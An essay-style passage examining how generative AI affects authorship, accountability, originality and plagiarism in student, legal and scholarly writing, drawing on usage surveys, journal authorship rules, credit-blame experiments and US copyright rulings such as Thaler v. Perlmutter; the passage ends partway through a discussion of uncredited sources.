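# Authorship, accountability and originality in writing shaped by generative AI

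## How people write with AI and what institutions use writing for

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a written request, or prompt. It became a common writing tool after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. People now use generative AI for essays, court filings, research papers, references and office reports.

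AI-assisted text is text in which a generative model supplied or changed anything from a single correction to the whole draft. Someone who learns that a letter is AI-assisted therefore still knows almost nothing about how it was written. Disputes over who wrote a text, what it proves about the writer and who answers for its mistakes mostly depend on those details.

### What a model does with a request

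AI writing tools run on large language models, which have learned from a huge body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers have trained these models further to follow instructions. A model takes in the user's instruction and any attached text, then produces an answer one piece at a time, each depending on everything before it.

Correcting, rewriting, expanding and drafting are mechanically the same operation, but they differ in how much of the result the user's own text determines. The rest comes from patterns in the training data and from any documents the tool looks up. For a correction, the model typically writes the passage out again, copying most of the words and changing a few. Only the instruction and the model's training to follow it keep a grammar correction from changing the meaning. For a rewrite, the draft still guides the content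 but no longer fixes the wording. The model has to supply the connecting reasoning when it expands bullet points, and often the examples and emphasis too. It supplies nearly everything when the user gives it only a one-line request.

### Five ways to produce a paragraph

Suppose a student is writing about automation, and a lawyer is arguing that an opponent answered a lawsuit too late. Each could produce a paragraph in any of five ways. The sentences below are invented.

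| Way of writing | What the writer gives the model | Student's essay | Lawyer's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | "Self-checkout machines dont just replace cashiers, they take away one of the few conversation some old people has in a day." | "Defendant recieved the complaint on March 3 and did not respond until April 2, so it's response is late." |
| Corrected | The finished text, with a request to fix the grammar | "Self-checkout machines don't just replace cashiers; they take away one of the few conversations some old people have in a day." | "Defendant received the complaint on March 3 and did not respond until April 2, so its response is late." |
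| Rewritten | A full draft, with a request to improve it | "Self-checkout does more than eliminate jobs: it robs isolated older people of their only daily conversation." | "Plaintiff properly served Defendant on March 3, yet Defendant waited until April 2 to respond. The response is untimely." |
| Expanded | Bullet points: "self-checkout, lonely old people, low prices not worth it"; "served March 3, 21 days, answered April 2" | "Supporters of self-checkout point to lower prices. But for an older person living alone, a chat at the till may matter more than any discount." | "Defendant had 21 days from service on March 3. That period ended on March 24. Defendant filed nothing until April 2 and has offered no excuse." |
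| Generated | One line: "Write an essay on machines replacing people"; "Argue that the defendant responded too late" | "Automation brings undeniable efficiency, yet it also raises profound questions about human connection." | "Courts have consistently held that a party who misses the deadline to respond forfeits the right to be heard." |

The corrected versions make the same claims as the originals, but the rewritten ones change them slightly. "One of the few conversations" becomes the "only" one, and "received" becomes "properly served", which is a legal conclusion the lawyer may not be able to support. The expanded filing adds that the defendant "has offered no excuse", which is not in the lawyer's notes. The generated filing contains no facts, and if the model goes on to name the courts in question, it may produce a fabricated citation, a reference to a case that does not exist.

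A single request can combine rewording with adding content. One student prompt in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) asks the model to "make this longer with better words" and attaches a single line about attending monthly meetings at a library. The student supplies nothing more to say, so the model would have to add material to make the text longer. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classifies as rewording a request that also tells the model to add what $11,000 paid for.

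A writer can also use several of the five ways in turn on the same paragraph. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, describes an author who drafts a paragraph, then asks AI to proofread it, then to find a citation, then to shorten it. Some tools now make these changes directly in the document, and the finished page does not show which request changed what.

Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, measured how much the final page can hide. They had 77 American college students write an essay about automation in an editor with ChatGPT built in, and logged every keystroke and every paste. Let HA be the words a student added and HD the student's own words that the student later deleted; let GP be the words pasted from ChatGPT and GD the pasted words later deleted. The human contribution ratio is the student's share of the words left at the end:

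$$HCR = \frac{HA - HD}{(HA - HD) + (GP - GD)}$$

The human edit ratio is the student's share of all the adding and deleting along the way, with the deletion of ChatGPT's words counted as the student's work:

$$HER = \frac{HA + HD + GD}{HA + HD + GP + GD}$$

A student might type a 300-word draft, ask ChatGPT to rewrite it at the same length, and paste the new version over the old. None of the typed words remain, so the contribution ratio is 0, while the edit ratio is 600/900, or about 0.67. A student who pastes in a 300-word essay generated from the assignment question scores 0 on both. The two essays could look much alike to a teacher, who could tell them apart only by using the log. The ratios are crude, though, because a student who asks only for grammar corrections and pastes back the corrected version also scores 0 and 0.67, even if 295 of the 300 words are unchanged.

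Sorting the students by these two scores produced four groups. The largest, 37 "Lead Authors", kept almost no pasted text. Fifteen "Collaborators" ended with a fairly even mixture of their own text and ChatGPT's. Eleven "Drafters" had mostly written something of their own and then replaced it with ChatGPT's version, and 14 "Vibe Writers" pasted in an essay and hardly edited it. It is mildly reassuring that nearly half wrote their own words when they could have used ChatGPT's, but no grade was at stake and the model, GPT-3.5, is now very old.

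Ideas are harder to trace than words. One Lead Author pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, took ideas from the answer and typed the whole essay. One Collaborator started from a generated essay, adjusted the style and adopted the position ChatGPT had picked. The five ways of writing with AI describe where the wording came from, but an essay in a student's own words can still make an argument that came from a model.

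### How many people write with AI

Nearly all students now use AI, but only a minority say they use it to write text for their assignments. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Of these, 94% said they had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, most often to get concepts explained (61%). A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it. The share who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work was 12%, up from 8% in the 2025 edition and 3% in 2024.

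American surveys show a similar pattern. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) reports that 57% of students used AI weekly in coursework, based on a survey of some 3,800 students in October 2025. It also reports that 54% used AI daily or weekly to edit or improve writing, and 36% to write papers. Those two figures appear to be shares of AI users, not of all students, because 64% on the same question reported getting help with difficult coursework that often, which is more than the 57% who used AI weekly at all. Pew Research Center (2026) found that just over half of US teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, according to *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, a digest of the Pew findings by CSBA, a school boards association.

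This evidence all comes from what students report. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) describes a survey of 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College and 1,003 students from across the US, conducted between June and September 2026, in which students reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) reports that a minority say they use AI for tasks such as writing essays, but most say they know peers who do. Students probably underreport their own use, but the share who know a user is weak evidence of how many users there are, because fifty classmates may all know the same heavy user.

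Detection software can check for AI use without relying on people to report it. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that Turnitin, whose tools universities use to look for cheating, found at least some sign of AI writing in half of the student work it assessed. It also reports that American students were handing their writing to AI at double the rate of British and Australian students. I would not read the 50% as the share of essays written by AI, since "some sign" can mean a few sentences and detectors make mistakes.

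Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week or more, and 16% daily. Daily use reached 24% in professional services. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that writing and editing was the most common purpose, named by 51% of the employees who used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Since 52% of employees used AI at all, roughly one American worker in four writes or edits with it on the job.

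Usage logs suggest that most writing with AI starts from existing text. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace chatbot during one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter were requests to edit text. Requests to refine existing text outnumbered requests for new text in all nine occupational groups reported, by 38% to 11% in real estate and by 26% to 16% in the creative arts. In ChatGPT's logs from 2025, about two-thirds of work-related writing requests involved modifying existing text, according to a summary from Harvard.

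"Editing" can mean much more than correcting errors, however. In the story-writing experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 38% of requests to the AI were for editing, which included condensing and restructuring, and 30% were for drafting. Spelling and grammar checks made up 3%. If office workers behave at all similarly, much of the editing recorded in the logs is closer to rewriting paragraphs than to correcting them. Counting requests also understates drafting, because a single request can produce a whole report, while a dozen edits may change only one sentence each.

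### Three jobs of a text

Whether this matters depends on why someone asked for the text. Institutions use writing for at least three purposes, and AI interferes with each differently.

Examiners set essays to find out what students know and can do. This worked, imperfectly, because a good essay was hard to produce without the knowledge. But the Office for Students, England's university regulator, reports in *Making AI work for students* (2026) that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge and skills those assessments are meant to test. Checking the text does not solve this problem, because even a generated essay with every fact right is poor evidence of the student's ability.

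A court filing or an engineering report serves as a guarantee that somebody has checked its contents. Who composed the sentences matters much less. Senior lawyers signed what their juniors drafted long before chatbots existed, and judges could accept that because the signature made someone responsible. Medical journals have a similar requirement. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) notes that the standard of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to be accountable for the accuracy or integrity of the work. AI weakens the guarantee by separating drafting from checking. A lawyer who wrote an argument about a late response unaided had to look up the deadline at some point, while one who generated it can finish without looking up anything.

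A witness statement, peer review or personal reference is meant to express the writer's own judgement or experience, and it can fail to do so even when it is fluent and accurate. Suppose a witness writes "I think the car was blue" and a model changes this to "The car was blue." Even if the car was blue, the court has lost the witness's doubt, which was part of the testimony. Checking other evidence cannot recover that doubt, because only the witness knows how sure they were. If a model supplies the opinions in a peer review, the editor does not get the reviewer's judgement but a model's, which the editor could have obtained directly.

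Whether the expanded paragraph is acceptable depends on which of the three jobs it is used for. A lawyer can properly turn bullet points into a filing this way, provided the lawyer deletes "has offered no excuse" if it is false. For a student, the answer varies by course. The bullet points may show enough of what the student has learned in an economics class, but a composition class teaches the part that the model did. A witness should probably not do it at all, because any detail the model adds to the notes does not come from the witness's memory.

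Institutions use writing for different purposes, so a rule that works in one often fails in another. Letting people use any tool if they check the result and sign for it is sensible for legal filings, but it would also let a student submit a generated essay after fact-checking it. A ban on AI, enforced in a supervised room, protects an exam, but in a law firm it would forbid harmless grammar correction and do nothing about the errors lawyers make by themselves. Allowing AI to fix the language but not the content suits many reviewers, especially those writing in a second language, but it doesn't suit a German composition exam, which tests the language itself.

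Fang and colleagues found some evidence against putting so much weight on purpose. They gave 727 people short descriptions of AI-assisted writing and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the AI use. The descriptions varied in whether the text was meant to evaluate the writer (as a cover letter is), inform readers or entertain them, and this had no main effect on the answers. But whether a writer needs to disclose AI use is a separate question from whether the text still serves its purpose, and none of the three purposes corresponds to a sworn statement or a signed guarantee. Still, the result suggests that ordinary readers and writers may not distinguish between purposes unprompted, which is a problem for any institution whose rules depend on those distinctions.

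Many texts also serve more than one purpose. A doctoral thesis is evidence of the candidate's ability, and other researchers will later rely on its data having been checked. A trainee doctor's notes on a patient show a supervisor what the trainee understood, while the next doctor on the ward needs them to be right. A carefully checked AI rewrite of those notes might be more useful to the next doctor but show the supervisor less of what the trainee understood.

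## Who counts as the author of AI-assisted text

Authorship is the relation between a person and a text that earns the person credit for it and obliges them to answer for it. Someone who writes a letter alone picks the words, decides what they say, means them and can defend them, so there is rarely any reason to consider these parts of authorship separately. Generative AI makes it easy to do some of them without the others. People who disagree about whether a chatbot user "wrote" something often have different parts of authorship in mind.

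### Four conditions of authorship

Composing means choosing the words. Controlling the content means deciding which claims, arguments and details to include. Endorsing a text means accepting that it says what one means, whoever or whatever composed it. Being able to answer for a text means being able to explain and justify it to others, and to bear the consequences if it is wrong.

The ability to explain a text is easy to confuse with the duty to answer for it, which comes from signing it. A lawyer who signs a filing without reading it is still responsible for it, but cannot usefully explain to a judge why it relies on a particular case.

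Dictation is an easy case. A manager who dictates a letter composes it, even though someone else types it, and a typist who fixes a grammar mistake does not become a co-author. But the manager has not endorsed the finished letter until they have read it, since the typist may have misheard.

Authorship is harder to assign in human ghostwriting. A speechwriter writes the speech and may privately disagree with all of it. The politician chooses the policy, approves the draft, delivers it and takes questions afterwards. Most people would call it the politician's speech, although few would treat it as proof that the politician writes well. Memoirs vary more, because a footballer who gives a ghostwriter forty hours of interviews controls the content far more than one who only skims the proofs.

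A committee report may have no single contributor who meets all four conditions. A secretary drafts it, members negotiate amendments, and the final vote commits people to paragraphs they argued against. Each member endorses the report as the committee's position without necessarily believing all of it. Anyone with a question about the cost estimates may have to find the member who worked on them.

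The table applies the conditions to the person whose name is on the text, or to the committee's members.

| Text | Composes the words | Controls the content | Endorses it | Can answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated letter | Yes | Yes | Yes, after reading the page | Usually |
| Ghostwritten speech | No | Usually, by instructing and approving | If they mean what they deliver | Usually |
| Committee report | A few members | Jointly | As a group | Different members for different parts |
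| Unaided | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Corrected by AI | Nearly all | Yes, if the meaning survives | Usually | Usually |
| Rewritten by AI | Partly | Mostly | If they check the new version | If they check what changed |
| Expanded by AI | Very little | The main points, until they edit | If they read it and agree | If they check what the model added |
| Generated by AI | No | The topic, until they edit | If they read it and agree | If they check everything |

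How a text is written determines who composed the words and how much of the content the writer controlled at the start. Whether the writer endorses the text and can answer for it depends mostly on what they do next. For example, an AI rewrite might change "received" to "properly served" in a lawyer's filing. If the lawyer notices the change and checks the service records, they can answer for the new sentence. A lawyer who wrote a whole filing unaided but misremembered the deadline is less able to answer for what it says about the deadline.

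Checking a model's draft does not restore full control, though. Someone who gets a single draft can delete anything they dislike, but they never see the arguments the model left out.

The case of people who cannot speak and who type to communicate is a good reason to doubt that an author must compose the words. According to *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026), people who use typing devices to speak typically produce 12 to 18 words a minute, against 125 to 185 in ordinary speech. The lead author, who has used these devices for over a decade, logged seven months of his own messages, trained a language model on them and then used its suggestions in daily conversation for three months. When he picks a suggested sentence, he has not composed it, at least not on that occasion. But he means it, he can reject it, and the person in front of him can ask what he meant. He also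 exercised some control in advance by removing expressions from the training data that he did not want the model to produce by itself. If composing were essential to authorship, some of his conversation would have no author, or its author would be a piece of software, and neither seems right.

Weinberg and colleagues describe earlier work in which some users were willing to give up a degree of authorship for speed when time was short, while others worried about authenticity.

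### The argument that AI cannot be an author

Medical journals do not treat composing as essential either. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes authorship rules for medical journals. Under the four criteria in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have:

- contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data;
- drafted the paper or reviewed it critically;
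- approved the final version;
- agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

A researcher who revises a colleague's draft can qualify as an author, but a hired writer who only writes the paper does not.

The usual argument against AI authorship relies on accountability:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
3. So an AI system cannot be an author.

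The logic is fine, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the two claims it rests on.

AI cannot answer for anything because it cannot bear the consequences. It has no career to damage and no money to pay in compensation. This is less obvious than it was in 2023, because a current model can defend a paper's methods at length, and may do so better than some of the paper's human authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journal editors, also points out that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

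The law can change. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) wrote only that language models cannot "currently" meet ICMJE's accountability criterion. They thought the models could arguably already meet two of the other criteria, by contributing to design or analysis and by drafting. A developer could also promise to pay for its model's mistakes, but then the developer, not the model, would be answerable, much as an insurer is.

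The claim that authors must be able to answer for their work is hard to apply to people who die before publication. Franz Kafka died in 1924, and *The Trial* came out the following year. He could not answer for the published book, and he had asked a friend to burn the manuscript, yet nobody doubts that he is the author. ICMJE's criteria contain no exception for a scientist who dies before publication. Taken literally, they would deny her authorship because she cannot approve the final version.

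One reply is that authors only need to have been able to answer for the work when they did it. Kafka could have explained *The Trial* while he was writing it, whether or not he would have wanted to. This saves the claim, but journals care about accountability because they need someone to contact when the data look wrong, and they can't contact an author who has died.

Editors could instead require only that each paper have at least one author who can take responsibility for it. That rule would allow a dead scientist to be listed with a living co-author, but it would also allow a chatbot to be listed with a human who accepts responsibility. ICMJE needs its stricter rule, under which every listed author must meet every criterion, to keep AI off the byline.

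The better defence of the strict rule may be that its two exclusions have very different effects. A dead scientist left off a paper loses credit she earned, whereas a chatbot has no use for credit, and listing it would give the human authors something to blame when a mistake came to light.

Anonymous authors are less of a problem. They can answer questions about their work, but have arranged things so that nobody can make them. Their ability to answer is of little use to a reader who cannot find them, unless a publisher knows their name and can pass on questions.

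Companies and government agencies are a harder case because they publish reports under their own names but are not people, which raises the question of why software cannot be an author too. The natural reply is that organisations answer for their work through their members, and a model has no members. ICMJE applies this principle to research groups. A group's name can appear on the byline, but the corresponding author must identify the members who can take credit and responsibility.

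When everyone who wrote an old company report has left, nobody at the company can explain it, but the company can still publish a correction or pay damages. A chatbot can explain what it writes but can't bear the consequences. If people still accept the company as the report's author, bearing consequences must matter more to them than explaining does, which weakens the case for counting the chatbot as an author.

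ICMJE's current rules bar chatbots from the byline on the standard grounds that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for whether a paper is accurate, sound and original. They make humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. In January 2026 ICMJE added a section on AI in publishing. The part headed *Use of AI by Authors* repeats the ban and rules out citing AI-generated material as a primary source. COPE's shorter statement, from February 2023, also bars AI tools from the byline and makes authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including the parts an AI tool produced.

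These rules demand more of authors who use AI than of authors who work with another person. ICMJE lets authors divide the work if each can identify who is responsible for which part and has confidence in the integrity of the others' contributions. A surgeon can rely on a co-author who is a statistician, because the statistician is responsible for the statistics. If a model does the analysis instead, one of the human authors has to be able to check it, because the model can't be held responsible.

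### Whether signing is enough

Even if AI cannot be an author, the person who signs AI-generated text is not necessarily its author. Suppose a researcher generates a literature review from a one-line request, reads it, agrees with it and puts her name on it. She is now responsible for every sentence, but she has not necessarily earned any credit. Under ICMJE's criteria, approving a paper and accepting responsibility for it would not be enough to make her an author. She would also need to have contributed substantially to the research.

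A person can endorse a text completely without being its author. Someone who buys a greeting card, agrees with its printed verse and signs it has endorsed the verse, but nobody thinks the buyer wrote it. Endorsement is also a less reliable basis for authorship than it seems, because writers sometimes approve AI text that misstates their views.

Anwar, a research consultant writing on the publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen*, argues that concealing substantial AI drafting is a new form of ghost authorship, which traditionally means leaving a substantial contributor off a paper's list of authors. He does not object to using AI to fix grammar or rephrase for clarity, and thinks this generally needs no disclosure. He would allow AI to write whole sections, summarize the literature or generate a draft from notes only if the researcher discloses the use and verifies the result. He also proposes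 a "humanity test", under which authors must rewrite or fully substantiate any section whose core claims they cannot defend or whose sources they cannot trace.

The opposing view is that AI is a tool like any other, so writers need not disclose using it any more than they would a typewriter. The classic statement of this view is the 1978 final report of a commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to study copyright and new technology. The commission compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an inert instrument that does only what a person directs it to do.

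Neither position is quite right. Anwar accepts that AI cannot be an author, so a hidden AI cannot be a hidden author. He notes that COPE's remedy for ghost authorship is to add the missing name, and here there is no name to add. Some of the harm of ghost authorship is also absent, because no uncredited writer loses recognition they have earned. But the named researcher still takes credit for work they did not do, and readers may trust the text more than they should because they think a specialist reasoned it through.

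The comparison with a typewriter fails for most of the ways people now write with AI, because a typewriter does not add claims such as "has offered no excuse" to a person's notes. The commission's description still fits a grammar correction reasonably well, but not a model that supplies the claims, because the user has not directed it to make those particular claims.

How bad the concealment is depends on what readers expect. Audiences know that politicians employ speechwriters, so an uncredited speechwriter deceives hardly anyone. Journal readers assume that the named researchers did the intellectual work. Teachers assume even more strongly that students did their own work, because an essay is usually meant to show what the student can do.

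Researchers seem to want a compromise. A commenter on Anwar's post described a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 researchers. About 65% thought it acceptable to use AI for the first draft of a paper, though only 8% had done so. Most of those who found it acceptable thought that authors should disclose it.

COPE has moved some way towards Anwar's view. Its 2025 retraction guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement, alongside identity theft and fictitious authorship, among the forms of misrepresentation that justify retraction (Retraction Watch, *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*). ICMJE is more cautious, and treats failure to disclose AI use as possible misconduct "in some circumstances". The caution seems sensible, because hiding an AI grammar check is very different from hiding an AI-written discussion section.

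### Full blame, partial credit

Porsdam Mann and colleagues use the idea of a credit-blame asymmetry to explain why someone might be fully answerable for a text and still not deserve much credit for it. On traditional theories of blame, a person can be responsible for a bad outcome through recklessness or negligence, without having intended it or worked at it. Deserving credit for a good outcome, however, requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. A chatbot lets people produce text with little of any of these, so it reduces the credit they deserve without reducing the blame.

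Suppose a lawyer generates a filing with AI and submits it after a quick skim. If it cites a case that does not exist, the lawyer is to blame, because checking citations is part of the job. But the lawyer deserves little credit if the filing happens to contain a brilliant argument and wins, since that was luck.

Using AI does not always produce this asymmetry, and the theory fits careless users best. A lawyer who tests six generated arguments, throws out five and rebuilds the last has shown real skill, though it is closer to an editor's skill than a writer's. Blame can also shrink when a model's error is well hidden, because it is hard to call a lawyer negligent for missing what a careful lawyer would have missed.

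Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether ordinary people judge this way. They analysed answers from 1,802 people in the US, the UK, China and Singapore, collected between July and September 2023. Each participant read one story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin generates the post with a standard language model, generates it with a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, or writes it manually using information from the internet. The post either helps many people or spreads harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

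The table shows how many points Robin gained or lost by using AI, compared with writing the post manually. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| US | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

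Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the results for manual writing there.

The loss of credit from using a standard model is large and appears in all three countries. As the theory predicts, blame did not clearly change in the US or China, but British participants blamed Robin more for using AI at all. They may have thought it was reckless to publish a chatbot's output after skimming it. Because Robin is careless in every version of the story, the experiment cannot show how people would judge a user who checked the post properly.

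Robin does no more work on the post with the personalised model than with the standard one, yet participants in the UK, the US and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit when the model was personalised. In China the difference was about 5 points and not statistically significant. People seem to have given Robin credit for the earlier writing used to train the model. That is fair enough for a blogger, but it would be a mistake in a classroom, because a new essay from a model trained on a student's old essays is poor evidence that the student understands the new topic.

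If people lose credit by using AI but still take all the blame, they have a reason not to disclose it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants, on how people declare authorship of texts they produce with a language model's help. According to Weinberg and colleagues, people often did not see themselves as owners or authors of AI-generated text, yet still declared themselves its authors. Personalising the model did not remove the effect. People's sense of ownership rose mainly when they had more influence over the text.

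So an onlooker may give Robin extra credit for using a personalised model, even if the personalisation doesn't make Robin feel more like the author. The two experiments addressed different questions, but together they are a reason not to treat a writer's feeling of ownership as a measure of the credit the writer will get.

The gap between who people feel owns a text and who they name as its author also appears with human ghostwriters. Draxler and colleagues told some participants that a human ghostwriter had produced the text. Those participants were more willing to see the ghostwriter as the owner, and the gap between ownership and declared authorship was wider than with AI. The samples were small and participants had little at stake, so the experiments are better evidence that the effect exists than of how common it is at work or in universities. Leaving AI off a byline is also not always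 dishonest. ICMJE tells researchers not to list AI as an author and to describe its help elsewhere in the paper.

### Copyright uses a narrower idea of authorship

American copyright law also requires a human author, but it uses authorship to decide whether anyone owns exclusive rights in a work and who owns them first. Those rights don't depend on whether the work is true or whether its author can defend it.

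In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied to register an image with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal. The judges reasoned from the Copyright Act as a whole, which ties the length of copyright to the author's life, provides for the author's widow, widower and children, and refers to authors' intentions. They were careful not to make any one of these features a requirement for authorship. Married women in nineteenth-century America, for example, were authors of copyrighted books even though the law barred them from owning the copyright.

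The judges also dealt with corporate authors. Under the Act, when an employee creates something as part of the job, the employer is "considered the author". The court read "considered" to mean that a human creates the work and the law immediately passes the rights to the employer. This is almost the reverse of a journal's approach, since an employer can hold an author's rights without contributing to the text.

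On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which leaves the appeals court's decision in place. The Court could still take up the question in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). The appeals court did not decide whether building and using the machine might make Thaler himself the author, because he had not raised that argument in time.

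In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office says that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright protection, and that people keep their rights in whatever they wrote that is still perceptible in the output. But it concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the expression to count as its author. A student therefore still holds the copyright in an essay that AI has corrected, though probably nobody does if AI generated the essay from a one-line prompt. Texts that AI has expanded or rewritten fall between these cases, and the Office judges them individually.

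A lawyer who files a generated argument may thus have no copyright in its wording and still be responsible for every citation in it.

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position on prompts in a federal court in Colorado. He used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at a state fair, and the Office refused to register it. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page, Allen compares his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera. In January 2026, the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal, arguing that Allen is claiming authorship of expression that Midjourney created.

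## Originality, plagiarism and debts to unseen sources

Calling a text original can mean that it comes from the person who presents it or that it adds something new. A student who has never read David Hume might work out that people never see one event cause another, only one follow another. The thought comes from her, but it isn't new, because Hume published it in the eighteenth century. Someone who asks a model to prove an open conjecture and gets a correct proof has a text that is new to mathematics, but they contributed only the request.

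An examiner learns more from the student's rediscovery, but a mathematics journal would much rather have the proof. Savulescu and Schuklenk make a similar distinction for academic work in general in *Forget Plagiarism*. They argue that if the aim is to increase knowledge, it does not matter whether a human or a model produced it. Universities deciding whom to promote or fund also need to know what the person contributed.

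An academic who sends a journal a paper she has already published is submitting work that comes from her but isn't new. Savulescu and Schuklenk call "self-plagiarism" a contradiction in terms, since nobody can steal from themselves. She is at fault for presenting old work as new to a journal that promises its readers new work.

An author can also supply a text's words but not its ideas. To test a tool that looks for AI-generated ideas, *IdeaLens* (2026) had a model write short stories, reduced each to an outline, and asked 17 computer science students and faculty to write the stories from the outlines alone. The 50 resulting stories averaged 837 words, compared with 502 for the model's versions, so the writers added a good deal. But the plots were the model's, so the writers were in much the same position as someone who turns a film into a novel.

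### Is submitting AI text plagiarism?

Plagiarism is presenting another's words or ideas as one's own. Contract cheating is paying someone to do one's work. A student who buys an essay and puts her name on it does both. If she instead named the writer and disclosed the purchase on the cover, she would not be plagiarising or deceiving anyone, but she still wouldn't have done the assignment.

Submitting AI text is plagiarism only if the words are "another's", and it is not obvious that they are. Bali notes in *Agentic and Equitable Educational Development For a Potential Postplagiarism Era* that the policy at the American University in Cairo emphasised not taking text or ideas from another human being, which, read literally, leaves out AI. She thinks the drafters obviously meant any words or ideas that are not the student's own. This is the better reading. A student who copies an unsigned leaflet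 has plagiarised it even if nobody can discover who wrote it, and it would be odd if that changed because the writer turned out to be a chatbot.

Most generated text does not plagiarize the people whose writing trained the model, because it contains no particular person's wording or distinctive idea.

Plagiarism also requires the writer to mislead the reader about where the text came from. A student who pastes in a generated paragraph misleads a teacher who expects unaided work, but not one who has told the class to use ChatGPT and knows that they did. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding PSE students' reactions to the postplagiarism concept*, describes an earlier survey of 393 students in Hong Kong. The students broadly agreed that submitting AI-generated text without acknowledgement is misconduct, but were unsure about using AI to find ideas or improve their writing.

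People often object that AI text gives its user an unfair advantage, which is a separate complaint from plagiarism. A student who copies a terrible article and fails has still plagiarised, despite gaining nothing. Having an expensive tutor may be an unfair advantage, but it isn't plagiarism. If the whole class hands in generated essays, nobody gains an advantage, though every mark is misleading.

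| What the student hands in | Another person's words? | Teacher misled? | Someone denied credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published article, unacknowledged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bought essay, unacknowledged | Yes | Yes | No, the writer sold it |
| A generated essay, unacknowledged | No | Yes, if the teacher expects the student's own work | Usually not |
| A generated essay, labelled as such | No | No | Usually not |
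| The student's own old essay | No | Yes, if the teacher expects new work | No |

An unacknowledged AI-generated essay counts as plagiarism if the word "another" in definitions of plagiarism includes software. However, it resembles a bought essay more than a copied article, because it mainly damages the teacher's evidence about the student.

This helps to explain why institutions classify it differently. An institution that reads "another" broadly can use its existing plagiarism rule, which staff and students already know. But a plagiarism rule tests whether students acknowledged using AI, while the issue in a course is usually whether they had permission. A separate offence of unauthorised AI use lets a university forbid a generated outline even when the student acknowledges it, and allow grammar corrections without a citation. Dalhousie University's *A.I. and Academic Integrity* gives a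 further reason: ChatGPT is not a person, so definitions based on copying others' words do not cover what its users do.

A separate offence is hard to draft, though. Carleton College's *Plagiarism and Artificial Intelligence* tells students that there is no single answer to when AI use becomes plagiarism or misconduct, and that instructors would agree on few, if any, hard rules. It also notes that many word processors, browsers and email programs now include AI tools that people have to switch off, so a student could break a blanket ban by accident. Bali adds that the more specific a policy's wording, the more often it will need updating.

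Savulescu and Schuklenk would drop plagiarism from academic policy because they consider it "functionally obsolete" now that a plagiarist can have a model rewrite a stolen text until no software recognises it. They would keep the bans on duplicate publication and other misconduct, and require authors to state in detail what was original in their work and what they contributed. But their argument only shows that plagiarism has become hard to prove. Their proposal has much the same weakness, since somebody still has to spot the duplicate, and an author willing to steal an argument will probably lie about it too. Savulescu and Schuklenk accept that authors can lie, but hope that having to lie at greater length will deter some of them.

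### What a scholar owes to Smith

*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which AI text might deprive someone of credit. A scholar gives ChatGPT some fragments of an argument and gets back a paragraph that seems to express exactly what the scholar was trying to say. The scholar does not know that the paragraph closely follows the ideas in an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. The model was trained on Smith's paper but does not name it, and may be unable to. The scholar publishes the paragraph, perhaps with a note that AI helped write it, and never mentions Smith.

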